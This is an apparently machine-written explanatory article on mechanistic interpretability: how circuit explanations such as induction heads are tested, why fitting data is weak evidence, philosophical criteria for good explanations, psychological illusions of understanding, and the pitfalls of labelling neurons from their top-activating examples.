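# Mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour and what makes them persuasive to researchers

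## What a mechanistic explanation claims

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network's behaviour is an account of which internal parts of the network produce the behaviour, what each part computes and how the parts connect. The field that looks for such accounts is called mechanistic interpretability, and most of its recent work is on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

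A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which sets the weights through many small corrections. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's exact output for any input, but nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to solve a task. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe this gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for understanding an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical implementation. Researchers know the implementation almost completely, as it consists of matrix multiplications on a chip. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about the algorithm, which they usually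 don't know.

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of online articles that began in March 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Scepticism about those methods was growing at the time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit definition and compared the task to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

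The meaning has drifted since. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that looks inside a network, work by one particular community, and all AI interpretability research. Some researchers want a stricter standard than any of these, a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the field's early work. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires that the work study a network's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. This is the useful definition for judging evidence, because an experiment could contradict an explanation that meets it.

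### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Processing starts with the embedding, a table that replaces each token with a list of numbers. This list is the initial state of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at each position in the text. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each later part of the network takes the stream as input and adds its own output back in. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way, the final state is therefore a plain sum:

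final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final stream into logits. Elhage and colleagues rightly emphasise this additive form, because a researcher can take one term of the sum and calculate how much it adds directly to the score of a given next token.

Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position, and another list called a key at that position and every earlier one. It assigns a large weight to positions whose keys align closely with the query. It then adds a weighted average of information from the positions to the stream at the current one. A researcher can know which positions a head draws on without knowing what it copies, and vice versa.

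MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Such a layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (for instance, replacing negative values with zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications belong to the layer's neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that any of these parts outputs on a given input.

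### Features, polysemantic neurons and circuits

An explanation has to give meaning to activations, which are only numbers. The usual unit of meaning is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, such as high on the third, low on the eighth and slightly positive on the rest. The more of that pattern an activation contains, the more strongly the feature is present. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and labelled the proposal speculative. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition, so that the activation must both predict the property and affect how the network responds to it.

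Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated features. A well-known example, from Olah and colleagues, is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

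Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why this happens. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so a network could represent each feature as its own direction with a little interference between them. Each neuron would then take part in many features. Researchers observe polysemanticity and conjecture that superposition causes it. As Barez and colleagues point out, the conjecture remains unproven for large language models. Work from 2024 showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, so finding them is not enough to establish superposition.

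A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. The parts may be features, neurons, attention heads or whole layers, depending on the level of detail the researcher chooses. The weights don't mark a circuit's boundaries, so identifying a circuit means making a claim about which parts carry out the behaviour.

### Where, what and how

Consider a text that begins "Anna Keller met the mayor on Tuesday. Later, Anna", and suppose that each name is a single token. A language model will tend to continue with "Keller". Elhage and colleagues studied copying of this kind in very small transformers that had two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They traced it to two kinds of head working in sequence, the induction circuit. Following the description by Barez and colleagues, it would work like this on the sentence about Anna:

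1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The stream at "Keller" now contains a record that "Anna" came before.
2. In the second layer, at the second "Anna", an induction head computes a query that aligns with the keys of positions whose preceding token was "Anna". "Keller" is such a position and gets a large weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of that token, "Keller", to the current position, which raises the logit for "Keller".

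This short account contains three claims. The first is about where the network computes the behaviour: in these two heads and, for the most part, nowhere else. The second is about what an activation represents: after the first layer, the stream at "Keller" represents the fact that "Anna" came before it. The third is about how the parts combine into an algorithm: match the current token to an earlier occurrence, then copy whatever came next. Papers often present the three as one, but an experiment that supports one claim may provide no evidence for the others.

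Suppose a researcher disables the two heads and the copying stops. That is good evidence about where the copying happens. But the copying would also stop if the heads followed a cruder rule, such as "repeat the most recent surname", because the text about Anna contains only one surname. Telling the rules apart requires a text with two surnames, such as "Anna Keller met Peter Novak. Later, Anna". Here the matching rule gives "Keller" and the recency rule gives "Novak". A researcher who ran only the first experiment would have found the right heads but could still have the wrong algorithm. The same caution applies to activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Barez and colleagues make the general point that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism behind it.

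Claims about what an activation represents can fail in another way. The record that "Anna" came before might be present in the stream without any later part using it, or it might be used but be only one of several copies. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a single direction in a language model's activations that pushes the model towards or away from declining a request, but this does not establish that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

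A proposed algorithm can account for the behaviour but be assigned to the wrong parts of the network. Several algorithms can also fit the same parts equally well, in which case researchers can't determine which is right with the tests they have. They can usually look for more evidence, because an algorithm tends to have consequences beyond the behaviour that suggested it. For example, the matching rule needs a record at "Keller" of what came before, and a head in an earlier layer has to put it there. A transformer with a single attention layer should therefore be unable to form an induction head, and Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two. The claim that these heads matter for copying would have given no reason to expect that result.

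Even a correct account may cover less than it seems to. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that induction heads are one component of the causal path, and that a complete explanation would also cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to a token to predicting it. The mechanism is more complicated still in larger models with MLP layers. All three claims also assume that heads and neurons are the right pieces to talk about. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering as three steps: decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do and testing the descriptions. They argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons and attention heads. If they are right, a test may fail because the description was wrong or because the researcher divided the network into the wrong pieces.

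### Sounding right and being faithful

An explanation is faithful when it matches the computation the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this *explanatory* faithfulness and distinguish it from the weaker *behavioural* faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the values the explanation predicts at each layer to be close to the network's activations there, over some stated range of inputs. On texts that mention only one person, the matching rule and the recency rule are equally faithful in the behavioural sense, but at most one of them describes what the heads do. Much of the literature on circuits uses "faithfulness" for the behavioural property alone, so a high faithfulness score may be little evidence that the intermediate steps match.

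Sounding right is a third property, and it depends on the reader as much as on the explanation. An explanation sounds right when it is clear, uses familiar concepts and leaves no obvious gap. The story of the two heads has all of these qualities, and would have them even if it were false. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological studies in which people preferred explanations that give a causal mechanism over other kinds, so a mechanistic story may have an advantage unrelated to its evidence. Barez and colleagues think researchers make this worse because they often demonstrate that their results are understandable and pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

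Whether researchers believe an explanation is a question of psychology and sociology that a survey could settle, but whether they should believe it depends on how well the evidence supports it compared with rival explanations. Expert agreement is some evidence that an explanation is correct, but how much depends on how often explanations that convinced those experts in the past turned out to be correct.

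### Why fitting the data is not enough

It is tempting to count an observation in favour of an explanation whenever the explanation predicted it. Probability theory asks for one more number: how likely the observation was if the explanation is false. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it says how far belief should move. Write the belief as odds, the probability that the explanation is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

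odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the explanation is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

Suppose a researcher initially gives the matching rule a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. She runs the model on the text with one surname, and it continues with "Keller". Say this output had a probability of 0.9 under the matching rule and 0.8 under its rivals, since nearly any copying rule would produce it. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the odds rise to about 0.28. Her belief rises only from 20% to about 22%, even though the explanation fitted the data very well.

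Now she runs the text with two surnames and again gets "Keller". If that result had a probability of 0.9 under the matching rule but only 0.1 under the rivals, the ratio is 9. Starting from the same 20%, her odds rise to 2.25, which is a probability of about 69%.

| Observation | Probability if the explanation is true | Probability if a rival is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
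|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surname, model outputs "Keller" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 22% |
| Two surnames, model outputs "Keller" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | about 69% |

The matching rule predicted both results equally well, so they differ in strength only because of how well the rival rules predicted them. It would take 19 independent weak observations to raise her belief as much as the single strong one did, and 19 texts with one surname each are far from independent, because whatever makes a rival rule succeed on one will make it succeed on the others. The strong test was also riskier for the matching rule. If the model had failed to output "Keller" when there were two surnames, her belief would have dropped from 20% to under 3%, compared with about 11% for the same failure with one surname.

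The figure of 0.1 is the weak point in this arithmetic, because it depends on which rival explanations the researcher has thought of. Suppose she missed the possibility that the heads copy the surname that followed any earlier name with the same first letter. That rule also outputs "Keller" after "Anna", since "Peter" starts with a different letter. If it deserved half the belief she had spread over the rivals, and gave "Keller" a probability of 0.9, the true figure for the rivals together was 0.5. The likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to 1.8, and her belief should have risen only to about 31%. To tell the two explanations apart, she would need to replace "Peter" with another name that starts with A, such as "Alan", and run the test again.

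## Why an explanation can convince without being well supported

Someone who reads the story of the two heads in a paper will probably look at the circuit diagram, follow the steps and decide whether the story makes sense, rather than work out likelihood ratios. Philosophers of science have studied what a mechanistic explanation needs besides making sense, and psychologists have measured how satisfied people can be with explanations that lack it.

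### Parts, activities and organisation

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do to bring about change. This is one of the three definitions that philosophers cite most, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability research aspires to be mechanistic in this sense. In the induction circuit, the main entities are the two heads, the activities are copying and matching, and the organisation is that one head comes a layer before the other. If an explanation runs A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for a specific activity,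 and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is.

Machamer and colleagues also point out that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible whether or not it is correct. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that cells build proteins directly on the DNA double helix, with amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) fitting into holes along it. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA instead, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA. Each hole's shape would determine which amino acid fitted it, and the order of the holes would determine the order of amino acids in the protein. This explanation had parts, activities and organisation, and it agreed with the evidence available at the time.

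The explanation was wrong, but nobody could have discovered that by studying it more closely. By 1958 biochemists had found that ribosomal RNA, which makes up most of a cell's RNA, has very similar sequences even in species whose DNA differs greatly. RNA that varies so little was unlikely to have holes varied enough to order the amino acids of so many different proteins.

### How it could work and how it does work

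Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, separates how-possibly models, which describe parts that might produce a behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe the parts that do produce it. His main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse nerve cells use as a signal. The equations predicted the pulse's form, threshold and velocity, among other things, and helped win them a Nobel Prize. The term for the sodium current contains the factor m³h, which Hodgkin and Huxley interpreted as describing four particles in the cell membrane. In their picture, sodium gets through only if three of the particles have moved, each with probability m, and the fourth is not blocking the way, which has probability h.

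Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for the particles they had imagined in the membrane. They could have used one variable instead of two, or equations of a quite different form, and fitted the data equally well. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so the fit barely favoured their picture over the alternatives. Researchers later found protein channels in the membrane that open and close by changing shape, and some features of the equations roughly matched them. Craver regards the match as luck. Reproducing a model's outputs likewise gives little evidence for a proposed circuit until somebody checks its parts.

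Craver also warns about filler terms, verbs such as "encode", "process", "inhibit" and "represent" that name a step without describing it. They are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they mark a gap, but people who forget this have what he calls an illusion of understanding. Interpretability researchers routinely use several of these verbs. "The early layers encode the surname and later heads process it" sounds like a mechanism, but it describes no activity that a researcher could look for. "The query aligns with the keys of positions that followed 'Anna'" does describe one, because a researcher can calculate the alignment.

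Following the philosopher James Woodward, Craver requires that if one part of a mechanism acts on another, changing the first can change the second. A rooster's crowing predicts the sunrise, but making the rooster crow earlier doesn't make the sun rise earlier. Deeper explanations also answer more questions about what would happen if conditions were different. But a relationship can pass Woodward's test without showing why it holds. Snell's law correctly predicts how the angle of light inside glass changes when someone changes the angle at which it enters, but it doesn't explain why light bends.

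Craver suggests several checks for telling real parts from convenient fictions. A real part should have a stable set of properties and make a difference to the behaviour. Researchers should also be able to detect it with independent techniques, use it to change other things and find it outside highly contrived conditions. Craver also expects a good explanation to cover side effects. When a sodium channel opens, for example, electric charge moves very slightly. This movement seems to play no role in the nerve's signalling, but a correct account of the channel has to predict it. The matching rule has a similar side effect. If the first head records the preceding token at every position, the record should be there even in texts where no name appears twice.

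Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They think interpretability researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, just as biologists describe the same animal as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. This view seems right, but two descriptions of the same attention heads can't both be true if they predict different outputs for the same text, whatever the researcher's purpose.

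### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collected requirements like these into a list called the Explanatory Virtues Framework. They distinguish explanatory *virtues*, properties that reliably indicate truth, from explanatory *values*, properties scientists prize in practice. People find an explanation convincing when it has the properties they value, but a valued property gives them a reason to believe the explanation only if that property also reliably indicates truth.

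To qualify, an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace a causal chain without gaps and make predictions that could fail. The virtues, which come from four perspectives in the philosophy of science, then help researchers choose between the explanations that qualify.

The Bayesian virtues draw on Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*. *Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, which is the top half of the likelihood ratio. *Precision* is high when an explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes. The *prior* is the explanation's probability given background knowledge. The logarithm of accuracy splits further into *descriptiveness*, which scores each observation on its own, and *co-explanation*, which is what the explanation gains by linking them:

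co-explanation = log (probability of all the observations together ÷ product of their separate probabilities)

Suppose that a model copies both surnames and place names. One explanation is that a single head does both jobs, and the prior probability that this head works is 0.5. Each observation then has a probability of 0.5, and so does the pair, because the head either does both jobs or neither. The pair would have a probability of only 0.25 if the observations were independent, so the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, which is one bit of co-explanation. A second explanation is that two independent heads do the jobs, each with a 0.5 probability of working. This gives the pair a probability of 0.25 and yields zero bits of co-explanation. Seeing both kinds of copying therefore favours the single head by two to one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this gain *unification* when they average it over all the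 data that researchers might have seen.

Thomas Kuhn's list, which overlaps with this one, includes accuracy, internal consistency, broad scope, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, which is success on data that were not available when the researcher devised the explanation. Simplicity has at least three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description in bits, and the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

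The Deutschian perspective, named after the physicist David Deutsch, requires an explanation to be hard to vary as well as falsifiable, which Karl Popper had already required of theories. The nomological perspective favours explanations that appeal to general laws, and a law has to hold for a reason. For example, if every member of a school board happened to be bald, that would not explain why the next member was bald too.

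Ayonrinde and Jaburi then use the list to rate four methods. Grouping a network's inputs or activations into clusters is falsifiable and can be simple, but it gives no causal account. Sparse autoencoders are second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They do well on accuracy but less well on being hard to vary, because some features have little effect on the model's output and researchers can add more features without a clear reason. Circuit research is strong on falsifiability and on predicting the effects of interventions, but weak on unification and laws, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's performance, though nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

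These ratings describe what each method rewards, so a good rating for a method is not evidence for any particular explanation it produces. The claim that the virtues indicate truth also rests on arguments from the philosophy of science. A more direct test would score many interpretability explanations on these virtues when they first appear, then check whether those with higher scores hold up better.

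### Stories that are hard to vary

An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. Deutsch's example is the Greek myth in which winter comes because Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. The myth is falsifiable, and the seasons in Australia do falsify it, but a storyteller could swap in other gods with other grudges and keep the same predictions. In the correct explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, every detail does some work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the idea precise with a score:

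score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score.

An explanation of a circuit can fit any result if its terms are defined only after the result is known. Suppose the explanation is that heads in the middle layers keep track of the most relevant person and copy that person's surname. Given the text "Anna Keller met Peter Novak. Later, Anna", the model might output "Keller", in which case Anna was the most relevant person. If it outputs "Novak", then Peter was, because his surname appears later in the text. If disabling one of the heads stops the copying, the head was important, and if the copying continues, the other heads compensated for the loss.

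The matching rule is much harder to adjust after a failed prediction. It depends on the records of "Anna" at "Keller" and "Peter" at "Novak", so a researcher could swap these two records and change nothing else. If the rule is right, the model should then continue with "Novak". If it still outputs "Keller", a small change to the rule won't explain the result, because without the records the second head has nothing to match.

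The researcher could still say that some backup head was unaffected by the exchange. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the philosopher Samuel Schindler's test for such added hypotheses. A hypothesis is ad hoc if it accounts for the awkward result but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge gives any evidence for it. Hers would pass if she had already seen such a backup head in similar models, but not if she had invented it just to explain this result, although she could then look for it.

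The flexible story fits either outcome of a two-outcome test, so it should be scored as giving each a probability of 0.5, or about 0.001 for the results of ten independent tests. If the matching rule gives the observed outcome a probability of 0.9 each time, it gives all ten results a probability of about 0.35, which is more than 350 times as high. But a reader who sees the results first will find that the flexible story fits all ten, and may treat it as if it had predicted each of them with certainty. Preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions before they run the experiment, prevents this. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends both preregistration and formal models to psychologists for this kind of reason.

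### What people find satisfying

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people judge their own grasp of mechanisms. After learning to use a 7-point scale, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower than they had at first. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

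This is the illusion of explanatory depth, and it has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. It is less certain what the illusion consists of. "How does this work?" can mean how to operate a device or how its parts interact, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse the two. Similarly, a researcher who can switch off a network's behaviour may mistake that ability for knowledge of the algorithm.

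Irrelevant detail can make a poor explanation seem better. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The good explanations supplied a reason, and the bad ones restated the finding in other words. The first of their three experiments had 81 participants, all novices, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on good ones. Students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience class showed the same pattern, and follow-up work found that the effect did not depend on length or jargon.

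McCabe and Castel reported that brain images make scientific claims more persuasive, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several further studies that failed to replicate their result. If the same is true for neural networks, an attractive circuit diagram is less likely to mislead researchers than the text beneath it.

People also favour explanations for reasons that have little to do with truth. According to research summarised in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, they prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or attach an empty label to the phenomenon. Such a label resembles Craver's filler term. For example, calling an attention head a "surname mover" may make an account of it seem more credible without adding any evidence.

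Most of the subjects in these experiments were lay people or students, so the results may not fully apply to interpretability researchers. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins in which experts judged that the irrelevant neuroscience made good explanations worse, while lay readers rated explanations higher when they contained it. Training evidently helps people recognise irrelevant detail. But studies have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts too, and the experts in the follow-up could use an established science to tell which details were irrelevant. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what happens inside a large language model, so expertise probably protects interpretability researchers less.

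*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people overrate their understanding partly because they feel they already know whatever they could easily look up. Interpretability researchers may be prone to this too, since they can look up every weight in the network.

### When simplicity is a reason to believe

Simple explanations are easier to understand and remember, but whether they are also more likely to be true depends on the kind of simplicity. A preference for them could therefore be a virtue or a bias.

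Adding claims to an explanation can never make it more probable. "These heads copy surnames" is at least as probable as "these heads copy surnames by matching first names", because the second includes the first. This kind of simplicity needs no further justification, but it means leaving things out.

An explanation with fewer causes is not necessarily more probable, because it is a competing explanation rather than the same one with details removed. Suppose a model shows two odd behaviours, which could come from one shared circuit or from two separate circuits. If 1% of similar models have the shared circuit, while 20% have each of the separate ones and these occur independently, the two-circuit explanation is less elegant but has a prior probability of 4%, four times that of the shared circuit. A researcher should prefer the single cause only if shared circuits are common enough or some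 observation fits it better.

Favouring short descriptions raises a similar problem. With logarithms to base 2, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of Deutsch's criterion amounts to a prior that halves with every extra bit of description. That prior is reasonable if networks tend to learn algorithms that are short in the researcher's own language, but they may not. "Surname" is one word in English, but the network could be using a dozen overlapping cues that have no English name. Williams and colleagues suggest that a model's output often comes from a complex combination of small routines that proved useful across tasks, in which case the shortest explanation will often be false.

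Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example of an explanation that is entirely true but not simple. A full list of every calculation that a network performs on an input is causal, precise and falsifiable, and it amounts to a proof that the network gives the resulting output, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. They reject it as a good explanation mainly because it isn't simple.

Simplicity is still a useful check on the other virtues. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that conspiracy theories are unusually good at accounting for odd facts and linking apparently unrelated ones, so they score highly on descriptiveness and co-explanation. But they need more and more special assumptions to do this. A circuit explanation that adds a new backup head after every failed experiment has the same fault, and a researcher who counts the additions will notice it sooner than one who asks only whether the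 explanation still fits.

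## Evidence from inspecting what a neuron responds to

A researcher who wants to know what a neuron represents usually starts with the inputs that activate it most. She runs the network on many texts or images, records the neuron's activation on each one, and sorts them by activation. Then she looks through the top ten or so for something they share and records it as a label, such as "song titles". The procedure also works for any direction in the network's activations, because the dot product of the activations with that direction gives one number to sort by.

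The label is a claim about every input, but the examples are only those that activate the neuron most strongly. In a dataset of 160,000 sentences, the top ten are one in 16,000. The researcher hasn't seen the sentences that activate the neuron weakly, those that name a song but leave the neuron inactive, or any kind of text missing from the dataset. If all ten sentences are questions about what a song means, then "song titles", "questions about meaning" and "quotation marks inside a question" fit them equally well, so the likelihood ratios between these labels are close to 1.

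### One neuron, three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem with BERT, an early transformer from Google. They treated each of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a whole sentence as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples for the same neuron described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

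To find out how common this was, the team had pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so the activations track something about the text. However, both found a pattern in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Finding a pattern is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary direction, although the samples were small (25 neurons and 33 directions). Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

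Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT's activations are laid out. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and therefore alike. A pattern they share isn't necessarily what the direction represents, and the top sentences from another dataset may share a different pattern. The four datasets occupied different regions of activation space, and a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's activations which dataset it came from. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found patterns in 56% of the cases they examined, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per case.

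Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The team divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from band to band. For 1.6% of the combinations of neuron and word, the trend was the same in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. But a researcher would struggle to spot these directions from top examples, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and she may not notice the one the examples share. Catching a false label is much easier, because she can repeat the search on a different dataset.

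### Labels written by a language model

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method had three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives texts along with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a label.
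2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and new texts, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

This improves on reading the top examples because the label is now used to make predictions that could fail. In announcing the work, which covered all 307,200 neurons, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than humans did. Scores went up when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them.

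Only about 0.6% of the labels scored 0.8 or more. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these labels. They used GPT-3.5 to list words and phrases that each label covers, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired (had an activation above zero). They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them. The neurons fired on 64% of the examples their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the examples that made the neurons fire. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday", and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia.

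These labels had high scores because of how OpenAI chose the test texts. Each score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If a fraction *p* of all texts contain it, the chance of that is

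1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of detecting a half-wrong label is 0.5%, so such a label will almost always get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues noticed during the project that their labels tended to be too broad, which is the error this score is worst at detecting.

The test by Huang and colleagues is stricter than OpenAI's claim. It counts any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI said only that a score above 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. A label could therefore fail the test without contradicting OpenAI's claim. Even so, someone who reads the label "days of the week" will wrongly expect the neuron to fire on Thursday.

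Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the network uses. They chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or putting a verb into the past tense. They applied activation patching to neurons whose labels mentioned the concept and counted how often the output changed as the label implied. On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring labels did about as well as neurons picked at random. They had a modest advantage only for numbers.

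Neurons selected simply because their activations correlated with the relevant words had far larger effects than neurons selected by their labels. The labels therefore missed neurons that mattered to the tasks, and their poor results can't be explained by each concept being spread over too many neurons for any selection to do well. Even so, it took hundreds of neurons to get these effects, and the team found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

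Vague wording also makes some labels hard to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that label predicts activation on "lasagne", so neither outcome would count against it. The flexible story about the "most relevant person" has the same fault.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, rank the evidence for such labels in a survey of 138 studies. They count selected activating examples alone as weak evidence. Evidence is moderate when the label predicts activations on unseen texts, including texts that should leave the feature inactive. The strongest evidence comes from counterexamples and from hard negatives, texts that closely resemble the positive cases but lack the property. For the label "song titles", a good hard negative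 would be a question about the meaning of a poem.

### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough use of inspection so far concerns ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) claimed that each one detects curves at a particular orientation. They split this into four claims: that the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to appear with curves; that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no important second meaning; and that together they span all orientations. The tests below address different claims, and most focused on a single neuron, 3b:379.

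| Test | Result | What would have counted against the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Generate images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible (feature visualisation) | Curves every time, even when the procedure rewarded variety | Images of something else |
| Look at photographs from the whole range of activations | Clear curves at the top, flawed ones lower down, mostly straight lines near zero, curves at other orientations at the most negative values | An unrelated subject at weak activations |
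| Trace which neurons in the previous layer caused the activation (attribution) | Neurons that responded to the curve in the photograph | Neurons that responded to something near the curve |
| Label over 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations | Strong activations went with curves | Strong activations without curves |
| Rotate photographs in small steps | A single peak for each neuron, at a different orientation | Several peaks, or none |
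| Draw artificial curves | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average | Weak activations on bare curves |
| Draw angles and gradually round them off | Stronger activations as the angles became rounder | Equally strong activations on sharp angles |

The attribution test showed that the contributions to 3b:379's activation came from the curve of the clock's rim in the many clock photographs that activated it most. Someone who saw only those photographs could have called it a clock detector. Before its final nonlinear step, the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, so the team could calculate exactly how much each earlier neuron contributed.

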